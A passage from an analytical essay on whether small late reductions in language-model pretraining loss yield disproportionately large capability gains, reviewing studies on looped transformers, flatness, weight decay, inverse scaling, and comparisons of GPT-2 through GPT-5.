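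There can be large differences in score between models with equal loss even when loss and score are strongly correlated. Huang and colleagues found correlations of about −0.95 between loss and average score. If the relation is a straight line, the standard deviation of scores among models with equal loss is about 31% of the standard deviation among all models. If the overall standard deviation were 15 points, a model's score would typically be about 5 points above or below the line.

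The test also doesn't require knowing the floor, because two models with the same loss on the same text have the same excess loss wherever the floor is. But it can't show how steeply scores rise as loss falls. Equal scores at equal loss would show only that the average loss is a good summary of what a model can do.

### Models trained on the same text

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how models' losses on different texts and tasks are related. The curve relating one loss to another depended mostly on the training data. Model size, training settings and even the tokenizer had little effect. The choice between a transformer, the standard design for language models, and Mamba, a very different design, also had little effect.

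Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this regularity the perplexity–capability correspondence. On their account, the training data determine a curve that relates loss to score on each task, and a model's loss determines its position on that curve. The curve can have any shape and isn't always monotonic, so models with equal loss can have equal scores even where lower loss brings worse results. Du and colleagues had also found that models trained on the same data scored about the same when their losses were equal.

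Lourie and colleagues illustrate the correspondence with models of 4 million to 268 million parameters, all trained on the same collection of educational web pages. They randomly varied the training settings and network shape, then tested the models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They also compared two placements of the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a workable range. One placement made the models much harder to train, but models with the same loss had similar scores whichever placement they used.

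This is weak evidence about large models. Models this small probably score little better than chance on the harder benchmarks, and models that guess get the same score whatever their loss. Lourie and colleagues assume the correspondence for most of the paper rather than test it. They also warn that it fails when the training data change, as it did when Krajewski and colleagues left most code and mathematics out of the training text.

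### Running the middle layers twice

*SMELT* (2026), a study of looped transformers by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, provides a more demanding test with fixed data. An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once, while a looped one repeats some of them, which adds sequential steps of computation without adding parameters. The repetition also takes more computing power, which could have explained the looped models' advantage in most earlier comparisons.

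The researchers removed this advantage by using mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and uses only eight for each token. In the looped models, they ran the middle half of the layers twice, made every layer narrower to offset the extra computation, and added experts to replace the lost parameters. In one pair, the width fell from 1,280 to 1,056 and the number of experts per layer rose from 192 to 288. The looped and ordinary models then matched to within about 4% in computation per token and in the memory needed for the context, and to within about 1% in total parameters.

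They trained 16 such pairs, with up to 54 billion parameters and about 215 billion tokens of text, and tested each pair at six training lengths. Both models in a pair were trained on the same text. The looped models had lower losses, so higher scores alone would not show that they did better at the same loss. The researchers so fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to score for the ordinary models, and measured how far the looped models scored above it. The table gives this excess in percentage points. Each row is labelled with the number of parameters the ordinary model uses for each token, which is much smaller than its total.

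| Parameters used per token | Average of 22 tasks | MMLU | World knowledge | Symbolic problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| 200 million | +0.9 | +1.0 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| 600 million | +1.0 | +2.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| 1.6 billion | +1.2 | +1.6 | +0.1 | +1.9 |
| All sizes | +0.9 | +1.3 | +0.3 | +0.7 |

At equal loss, the looped models scored about one point higher, and their advantage on the 22 tasks grew with model size. In the largest models, it was greatest on symbolic problems and almost absent on world knowledge. This is what one would expect if extra sequential computation helps a model reason but not store facts. *SMELT* also cites earlier experiments by Saunshi and colleagues in which looped models had a worse loss than ordinary models trained with the same computing power, yet improved disproportionately on reasoning tasks.

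Lourie and colleagues may have seen no such difference because it grows with model size and their models were small. A gap of half a point is easy to miss in a noisy plot. The looped models' excess is less certain at the lowest losses, where some of them had a lower loss than any ordinary model, so the researchers had to extend the fitted curve beyond its data.

The looped models' reduction in loss was about one and a half times as large on documents of more than 256 tokens as on shorter ones, whereas adding parameters to an ordinary model reduced loss about equally on both. The looped models needed about 20% less computing power than ordinary ones to reach a given loss on code, and 15% less on web pages. They also made better use of worked examples. Their average score on 16 tasks was 0.9 points higher than the ordinary models' with no examples in the prompt, and 1.9 points higher with one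 or more.

One model can therefore predict long documents and code better than another with the same average loss, if it predicts other text worse. The benchmarks may depend on the kinds of prediction that looping improves. On nine tasks with free-form answers, the looped models' loss on the correct answers was also lower than their overall loss implied, by 0.008 nats on average. This result shows that the average over all text is too coarse a measure of prediction, as the experiments with weighted tokens also suggested. It doesn't show that capability improved independently of prediction.

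### Flat and sharp solutions

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) made the most direct challenge to loss as a measure of capability in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They compared models that had reached the lowest possible loss on simplified datasets. The models' performance on later tasks still varied with how long training continued after the loss stopped falling, the size of the model, and the training algorithm.

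This result is a problem for the claim that small late reductions in loss bring disproportionately large gains in capability. The loss of these models could not fall any further, yet some of them still became more useful, so the difference between them must have been something that loss does not measure.

Liu, Xie and colleagues traced the difference to flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the model's parameters change slightly. One measure adds up the curvature of the loss in the direction of every parameter:

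Tr(H) = Σ ∂²L/∂θᵢ²

L is the loss and θᵢ is the i-th parameter. At a minimum of L, a small sum means that the solution is flat, so the loss rises slowly as the parameters change, and a large sum means that the loss rises steeply. Among models with the same minimal loss, the flatter ones did better on later tasks. The researchers also proved that the random noise in ordinary training favours flat solutions, which would explain why continued training helped after the loss had stopped falling.

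In later tests outside these simplified settings, flatness has not reliably predicted model quality. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) examined fine-tuning, in which a finished model is trained further on examples of a particular task. The researchers work for Baseten, a company that runs AI models for customers, and used four customer datasets with models from the Qwen3 and Llama families. Among models with the same loss, flatness did not reliably improve their predictions of quality. One training algorithm, Muon, produced flatter solutions than the usual one on all four datasets, but the models performed the tasks about equally well.

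Loss itself did better in that study when O'Neill and colleagues compared runs that used the same model, dataset and training method. Lower loss went with higher judged quality, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88, where −1 would mean that the order by loss exactly reversed the order by quality. Loss did not rank models correctly across families. The loss here is on the fine-tuning task and not on general text, but the pattern resembles the one in pretraining, where loss is most informative when little else varies.

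### Worse after pretraining, better after fine-tuning

A developer who intends to fine-tune a model cares more about how well it learns from fine-tuning than about its abilities at the end of pretraining. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that the model with the lowest loss is not always the one that learns best. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, and developers commonly set it to 0.1. Han and colleagues varied it from 0 to as much as 10 in models with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks, including six that require written-out reasoning.

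The clearest reversal came from a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens, or about 140 tokens per parameter.

| Weight decay | Loss after pretraining | Average on five common-sense tests before fine-tuning | Order on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 61% | Worst of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% | Best |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% | Second |

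Before fine-tuning, the scores followed the loss, as the perplexity–capability correspondence predicts. Lourie and colleagues also varied weight decay, among other settings, and they too tested models without fine-tuning, so the two studies don't conflict. Loss may reflect what a model can already do but poorly predict what it can learn through fine-tuning.

The largest difference in loss here, almost 0.1 nats, is not small. If the refitted Chinchilla formula applied to this model, training on only a quarter of the text would raise the loss by about that much. Yet the model with the higher loss did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

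A reversal in one group of models could be partly due to small differences in training, because Han and colleagues took the model with weight decay 0.1 from an earlier project and trained the others themselves. But in two of the other four groups, they also found that some models with higher loss did better after fine-tuning. In all four groups trained at 20 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 1.0 gave the best results on reasoning tasks, whereas the weight decay that gave the lowest loss ranged from 0.5 to 1.0.

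Han and colleagues looked for the cause and found that models with stronger weight decay had a smaller gap between how well they fitted their training text and how well they fitted new text. A simple classifier could also more easily use these models' internal representations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, or to sort news articles by topic. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning therefore has less to rebuild. They stress that this is a correlation, and that a lower loss might matter more than ease of learning in models that are very large or trained for much longer.

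### Lower loss on molecules

Chemists use language models on molecules written as strings of symbols. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) asked whether lower loss makes these models better at predicting the properties of molecules. They hid 15% of the symbols in each string, trained models to fill them in, and tested the models on 36 tasks, such as predicting quantum-mechanical properties.

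They lowered the loss by three routes, changing one factor at a time. The result depended on the route.

| How they lowered the loss | Range | Effect on the 36 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models | 60,000 to 204 million parameters | Mostly better |
| More text | 0.7 to 42.4 billion tokens | Better up to about 2.7 billion tokens, then little gain or some decline |
| Longer training | Up to four passes through the largest text | Little gain after fine-tuning, and often a decline without it |

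In the experiments on longer training, Sagawa and Kojima saved a model with 4.87 million parameters at 17 points during training. To measure what it had learned by each point, they froze it and trained only a linear predictor on its internal representations. On 26 of the 36 tasks, the predictor's results tended to worsen as the model's loss fell. On average, performance peaked before the end of the first pass through the training text. The model's loss on the molecules used in the tasks continued to fall, so the decline wasn't just due to unfamiliar molecules. The flatness measure used by Liu, Xie and colleagues also failed to predict which versions would do well.

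These late reductions in loss helped little or not at all on most tasks, the opposite of what the last-bits claim predicts. But the model was very small for the amount of text it was trained on. Even one pass gave it more than 8,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla. With so little capacity, it may have had to give up generally useful features to predict symbols slightly better. Strings of atoms also lack the arguments and stories from which a model of English might learn to reason.

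How a model reaches a lower loss does not always matter this much. Qin and colleagues found that small language models fell on the same curve whether they had trained on fresh or repeated text.

### When larger models do worse

Tasks on which larger models do worse are another kind of counterexample, because a larger model usually has a lower loss. Xinyi Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on facts from synthetic knowledge graphs, which are networks of entities joined by relations such as "is the parent of". They left some links out and tested whether the models could infer them from chains of other links. Beyond a certain size, larger models got worse at this, which the researchers attributed to excessive memorisation.

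This is a small-scale example of nostalgebraist's worry, in which a model stores links instead of learning the rules that connect them. However, the best model size grew with the complexity of the graph, so a model too large for one graph may suit a more complex one. Web text is far more complex than these graphs, and a model that reads most of it only once has less opportunity to memorise it all.

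McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) collected natural-language tasks of this kind through a public contest with prizes. Their paper, *Inverse Scaling*, describes eleven tasks on which larger models tended to do worse. In one, a person accepts a bet that is likely to lose money but happens to win, and the model must say whether the decision was right. In all the worked examples in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose. Larger models were more likely to pick up this misleading pattern and judge the decision by its outcome.

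Most of these declines reversed in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters, the largest of them trained with about five times as much computing power as the largest model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six of the eleven tasks, fell throughout on four, and rose throughout on one. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 reversed the decline on the task about bets.

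A U-shaped curve gives the last-bits claim some support, because only the later increases in scale bring the correct behaviour. A medium-sized model has learned to notice the pattern in the examples, and a larger one has also learned when to ignore it. The studies show that the early direction of a curve can be a poor guide to its later course. But they compare models by size or computing power rather than loss, and GPT-4 had also been through post-training, so they don't show how much of the recovery came from better prediction.

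### Gaps as large as the gains

The looped-transformer experiments allow a rough comparison between the effect of loss and the effect of everything else. Two ordinary models in *SMELT*, which differed mainly in their number of experts, had losses of 1.9445 and 1.8735 and averaged 24.9 and 29.3 on 22 tasks, a gain of about 0.6 points for each 0.01-nat reduction in loss. At this size the looped models scored 0.9 points more than expected from their loss, which an ordinary model would match by reducing its loss by about another 0.014 nats. The refitted formula implies that a model like Chinchilla would need about 70% more computing power for that reduction.

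Looping also lowered the loss, by about 0.02 nats at this size, which would be worth about 1.3 points at the same rate. Average loss therefore did not explain roughly 40% of the looped models' total advantage. Someone who saw only the lower loss and the higher score would have concluded that late reductions in loss are worth much more than they were for the ordinary models.

Individual models vary even more. The researchers also trained a series of models that differed only in how many of their twelve layers they looped. The last column below gives the score predicted from each model's loss by extending a straight line through the two ordinary models.

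| Layers looped | Loss | Score | Score predicted from loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8562 | 30.8 | 30.4 |
| 4 | 1.8524 | 31.2 | 30.7 |
| 6 | 1.8517 | 29.7 | 30.7 |
| 8 | 1.8544 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| 10 | 1.8572 | 31.5 | 30.4 |
| 12 | 1.8601 | 30.8 | 30.2 |

The losses differ by less than a hundredth of a nat, so the predicted scores differ by at most about half a point. The actual scores span two points, and the model with the lowest loss has the lowest score. In a similar series with fewer experts, the model with the lowest loss has the highest score. The researchers trained each model only once, and chance differences between training runs may account for much of the scatter. For this reason, they chose how many layers to loop by loss rather than by score.

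Loss still predicts scores well over a wide range. It accounted for 97% of the variation in the ordinary models' average score on the 22 tasks, because their losses differed enough to outweigh the other influences. But the last-bits claim concerns small differences in loss, where the other influences are as large as the effect it describes. If scores varied as much as in the table above, a researcher would need about fifteen models at each of two losses 0.01 nats apart to detect the expected difference in scores at two standard errors. Developers usually train only one version of their largest model, and they change its design, data and settings along with its loss, so a higher score can't be credited to the lower loss alone.

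## What released models show, from GPT-2 to 2026

Each new generation of language models is a natural experiment on the last-bits claim, because developers use more computing power, the loss falls, and the public sees what the new model can do. If late reductions in loss add more capability than early ones, each generation should gain more capability per unit of loss reduction than the one before.

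Comparing successive released models is a weak experiment. There have been only a few generations, and developers change a model's size, training text and design together. The steps between generations are also large. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and an ability that grows smoothly over that range looks sudden when only those two models are compared.

The choice of tests can exaggerate recent gains too. In early BIG-Bench results presented in 2021, the average score rose slowly with model size up to about 10 billion parameters and much faster after that. One reader pointed out that contributors had a reason to submit tasks that existing models couldn't do. Scores on such a collection would start rising quickly at about the size of the newest models, even if capability in general weren't improving faster at that size.

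### Did the loss halve between GPT-2 and GPT-3?

The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is the one that persuaded Gwern, who thought it had halved the loss. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he puts GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at about 1.73. The first figure is the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of about 10, which he read from a chart, so it is in bits per token. For the second he used a formula from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020):

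L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the amount of computation used in training, in petaflop/s-days (a thousand trillion operations a second for a day). GPT-3 used about 3,640. The formula extends the power laws that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported for smaller models, and its results appear to be in nats. A perplexity of 10 is 2.30 nats, so in consistent units the loss fell from 2.30 to 1.73, a drop of a quarter rather than a half.

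A separate measurement supports this reading. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) tested the largest GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on samples from the same collection of 22 kinds of writing. GPT-2 scored 1.0468 bits per byte and GPT-3 scored 0.7177. At the collection's average of 0.29335 tokens per byte, these are 2.47 and 1.70 nats per token. GPT-3's 1.70 nats is close to the formula's 1.73, whereas the same result in bits would be 2.45.

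Gwern's two figures also come from different test texts, so the quarter is only approximate. The table compares it with results from three tests that used the same text for both models. The losses for Penn Treebank and LAMBADA are converted from published perplexities.

| Test | GPT-2, nats | GPT-3, nats | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern's figures in consistent units | 2.30 | 1.73 | 25% |
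| The Pile | 2.47 | 1.70 | 31% |
| Penn Treebank (newspaper articles) | 3.58 | 3.02 | 16% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 2.15 | 1.10 | 49% |

The correction helps Gwern's argument in one respect. He reasoned that if halving the loss had brought so much, another cut of about 30% might bring a good deal more. He expected that cut from a model with up to a thousand times GPT-3's computing power, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.24. In his mixed units, the loss fell by 1.6 from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and would fall by only 0.5 in the next step. In nats, the two drops are 0.57 and 0.49, so the next step would reduce the loss almost as much as the last. GPT-3's gains over GPT-2 also came from a drop about a third as large as he thought, which makes each unit of loss look more valuable.

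But a loss of 1.24 nats is far below both floors fitted to Chinchilla's losses, 1.69 and 1.82. The texts and tokenizers differ, so the comparison is loose. Still, the formula has no floor, so it must fail at some point, possibly before Gwern's next step is complete.

GPT-3 may have halved GPT-2's excess loss. Its loss on the Pile was 0.33 bits per byte lower than GPT-2's, which is half of GPT-2's excess if the floor for that text is 0.39, 60% if the floor is 0.5, and 74% if it is 0.6. Nobody knows the Pile's floor, but 0.39 would be low for a collection that is mostly English prose.

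So the most celebrated jump in capability came from a reduction in loss that was large by any measure. At most, it shows that greatly reducing the loss of a mediocre predictor brought abilities that surprised people. It can't show how much capability a small reduction brings when a model is already near the lowest achievable loss.

### Which texts improved

Gao and colleagues reported the loss on each kind of text separately. The improvement was very uneven.

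| Kind of text | GPT-2, bits per byte | GPT-3, bits per byte | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code from GitHub | 1.65 | 0.56 | 66% |
| European Parliament proceedings, in many languages | 1.77 | 0.75 | 57% |
| Wikipedia | 0.97 | 0.60 | 38% |
| Scientific papers, mostly physics, mathematics and computing | 1.14 | 0.77 | 32% |
| Books | 1.03 | 0.71 | 31% |
| General web pages | 0.94 | 0.71 | 24% |
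| Film and television subtitles | 1.11 | 0.91 | 18% |
| Mathematics problems | 2.44 | 2.02 | 17% |

Loss fell most on code and on languages other than English, which GPT-2 had probably seen little of. The code figure is erratic, because a smaller GPT-2 scored 1.32, much better than the largest one. GPT-3's training text included Wikipedia, so part of its gain on Wikipedia may come from memorization. Loss fell least on the mathematics problems, which require exact reasoning more than anything else in the table.

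This pattern gives little support to the view that the improvement was mainly in deep skills. It fits better with the model being larger and having read more kinds of text. GPT-3's loss was also already below 0.7 bits per byte, Gwern's figure for people, on 8 of the 22 kinds of text.

The LAMBADA result looks more favourable to him. The test contains only passages whose last word independent readers had guessed correctly, and the answer usually depends on the whole passage. GPT-3 cut the loss there by almost half, far more than it cut total loss on ordinary text. However, if readers agree on the last word, it carries little entropy, and nearly all of a model's loss on it is in excess of that entropy. A 49% fall in this excess loss is no greater than the share that GPT-3 probably removed from the Pile as a whole.

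Gao and colleagues also showed how much the training text alone can affect a model. They trained three models of identical design, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on equal amounts of three kinds of text.

| Training text | Loss on the Pile, bits per byte | Accuracy on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 0.94 | 50.1% |
| English web pages, filtered for quality | 1.33 | 49.7% |
| English web pages, unfiltered | 1.13 | 43.8% |

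Training on the Pile instead of the filtered web pages cut the loss by 29%, almost as much as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but accuracy on LAMBADA hardly changed. Training on unfiltered pages instead of filtered ones also cut the loss, but accuracy fell by six points. A model can lower its loss on a collection by training on more text like it. Some of GPT-3's advantage over GPT-2 must come from this, but the totals don't show how much.

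*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* raises a version of this objection, that lower loss might come only from "modeling spurious details of our training corpus". To address it, OpenAI tested GPT-3 and seven smaller models on a wide range of tasks and reported consistent gains as loss fell. This is better evidence than the comparison with GPT-2, because the models form one planned series. It shows that lower loss and higher scores went together, but not that the later reductions in loss brought disproportionately larger gains.

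Across both families, Gao and colleagues found "a clear scaling law without diminishing returns". Their fitted line is roughly

bits per byte = 2.55 − 0.167 × log₁₀ N

where N is the number of parameters, which they had to guess for the GPT-3 models because OpenAI had not said which sizes it was offering. Each tenfold increase in size removes the same 0.167 bits, so returns are constant per tenfold increase and fall steeply per added parameter. The line can't continue for long. It would reach a loss of zero at about 1.7 quadrillion parameters, and no model can predict English perfectly.

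### Could anyone have foreseen GPT-3's abilities?

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, published a debate about how abruptly powerful AI would arrive. Much of the discussion below it was about GPT-3.

Matthew Barnett, who later developed the Direct Approach with Besiroglu, posted a chart of the best perplexity on Penn Treebank over time. GPT-3 was only a year or two of ordinary progress ahead of the trend, which he did not find very impressive. He suggested that GPT-3 had drawn so much attention because OpenAI was good at marketing, but later retracted the word "marketing".

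Gwern replied that GPT-3's impact had "nothing whatsoever to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank". He argued that extending the line could predict the next perplexity, but not the perplexity at which a model would start to learn tasks from a few examples, write useful programs or break into computers. He asked Barnett to name anyone who had said in 2018 what models of GPT-2's and GPT-3's size would be able to do, and Barnett could not. Gwern suspected that the smooth average hid hundreds or thousands of separate S-shaped improvements, which resembles what Wang and colleagues later found for single tokens.

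Barnett answered that his claim was narrower: GPT-3's measured performance had been roughly predictable, and few people had tried to predict anything more specific. Another reply cited Google's chatbot Meena, whose human ratings for conversation improved almost linearly as its perplexity fell.

The Meena result supports the last-bits claim less than it might seem to. Perplexity rises exponentially with loss, so equal cuts in loss bring smaller and smaller cuts in perplexity. Going from a perplexity of 20 to 10 and going from 10 to 5 each remove 0.69 nats, but the second step lowers perplexity by only half as much. If ratings follow perplexity in a straight line, the second step also improves them by only half as much, so on this measure late reductions in loss were worth less than early ones.

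Edouard Harris offered a way to reconcile the two sides. Abilities may grow along smooth S-shaped curves while developers increase model size in large jumps, so a single jump can carry a model from the bottom of a curve to halfway up. He thought this had happened with GPT-3's arithmetic. Another commenter compared loss with the ratings of programs that play the board game Go. A rising Go rating is useful for forecasting because people know a human champion's rating and can see when the program will pass it, but nobody had identified the corresponding points on the perplexity scale.

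Yudkowsky largely sided with Gwern and said he cared about milestones, which are hard to define in advance. Christiano said he was happy to extrapolate revenue or benchmark scores and bet on the results. They agreed on one concrete test, whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% or more, and Christiano eventually gave about 8%. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard.

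Both men had thought it unlikely, so the outcome favours Gwern's view that particular abilities were hard to predict from trends in loss. But those models had gone through extensive reinforcement learning and reasoned at length before answering, so it is not a clear case of lower loss suddenly producing new abilities.

### GPT-4's forecasts

OpenAI met part of Gwern's challenge with GPT-4. The GPT-4 Technical Report (2023) describes using much smaller training runs to forecast the model's final loss and its success rate on some programming problems. Forecasting a coding score is an advance on extrapolating perplexity. But OpenAI could not forecast every task. On the task about risky bets, performance had declined as models grew, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

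An accurate forecast also doesn't show whether late reductions in loss improve capability more than earlier ones, because a steep curve can be as predictable as a flat one. To measure the steepness, an outsider would need the losses of GPT-3 and GPT-4 on the same text, and OpenAI did not publish them.

Ord estimates that GPT-4 used about 70 times as much computing power as GPT-3. If a hundredfold increase halves the excess loss, as in the first Chinchilla fit, GPT-4 would have removed a little under half of GPT-3's excess loss, making it another large step rather than a small late one. This rough estimate ignores changes in data and design. GPT-4 had also been through post-training, which the original GPT-3 had not.

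### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, comes closer to testing the effect of late reductions in loss. OpenAI presented it mainly as the product of a much larger pretraining run, not as a model trained to reason at length. In OpenAI's tests, it recalled facts clearly better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, and also did better at mathematics and science. On competition mathematics, however, it scored far below o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering.

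Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, found GPT-4.5 a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to. In 2021, nostalgebraist had made a similar prediction, that a larger model would improve slightly across the board instead of reaching a new level of ability. GPT-4.5's gain in factual recall is also consistent with what Roberts and colleagues found, that knowledge benefits most from additional parameters.

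GPT-4.5 did not bring a leap in reasoning, but this does not refute the claim that small late reductions in loss bring disproportionately large gains. OpenAI did not publish the model's loss, so the reduction may have been very small, and a modest gain from a tiny reduction would still be a high return per unit of loss. The results do suggest that returns per unit of computing power were poor compared with those from reasoning training at the time.

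GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored higher than GPT-4.5. That September, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute. If the estimate is right, capability rose from one flagship model to the next without a larger training run. Better data or algorithms could still have given GPT-5 a lower loss, so the comparison is weaker evidence that capability can rise without a fall in loss.

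### Rising scores and missing losses

Comparisons like these were easier when developers published losses. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its model Gopher, reports bits per byte on many parts of the Pile, alongside figures for GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, a rival model. Even then, the ranking varied with the kind of text. Of 16 kinds, Gopher had the lower loss on eight, matched Jurassic-1 on one, and had the higher loss on seven. Outsiders could also measure GPT-3's loss themselves, as Gao and colleagues did through OpenAI's online service.

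The public record on the leading closed models of 2025 and 2026 consists mostly of capability measures. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so people can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Scores on this index and METR's task horizons have both continued to rise, but without the models' losses we can't tell how much capability a given reduction in loss brought.

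A plot of horizon against loss can also look steeper or flatter depending on whether horizons are measured in hours or in doublings. If a model's horizon goes from one hour to two and then to four, the second gain is twice the first in hours but equal to it in doublings. Epoch's index raises a similar difficulty, because ten points at the top may not be worth the same to users as ten points further down.

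Up to early 2025, METR's time horizons grew about elevenfold every two years. The estimated fall in excess loss over two years would account for only about a twofold increase. Post-training, longer reasoning and better tools could account for much of the rest without lowering the loss on general text.

Measuring a finished product's loss would not solve the problem, because post-training teaches a model to write what a helpful assistant would write. Its probabilities then no longer describe what comes next on an ordinary web page, and its loss on such text can rise while it becomes more useful. Researchers need the loss of the base model, before post-training, which outsiders can measure only if the developer releases that model.

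*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* measured a higher loss for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base than for Kimi-K2-Base, although Kimi-K2 is older. So even among open models, a later release does not always have a lower loss. The two models come from different companies and were measured on short contexts, so the comparison is weak evidence of how good either base model is for long tasks.

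### What post-training might do with a small reduction

Post-training obscures the effect of loss and could also multiply it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed, so it learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

Suppose one base model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts and a slightly better one solves it once in 100. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the first has about a 10% chance of finding at least one solution, while the second will almost certainly find several. Training could then enable the second model to solve such problems reliably but leave the first no better at them.

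A tiny difference in loss could be enough to cause this. Making a 1,000-token solution a hundred times as likely takes a total reduction of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which is less than 0.005 nats per token. This is probably the most favourable case for the last-bits claim in current systems, because a reduction too small to notice on a loss curve could determine whether later training works.

The example assumes that the loss is lower because the model predicts the tokens of the solution better. If the better base model has only learned more surnames, its chance of solving the problem stays the same. Developers can also work around a low success rate by starting with easier problems or by first training the model on worked solutions. Either method could erase the better model's advantage.

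Some of Han and colleagues' models with higher loss did better after fine-tuning than models with lower loss, which is a further reason for caution. But they fine-tuned the models on examples and did not use reinforcement learning. A direct test would apply the same reinforcement learning, on the same problems, to several base models from one family that differ slightly in loss. If the last small reductions in loss matter in the way the example suggests, the models' performance should differ much more after that training than before it.
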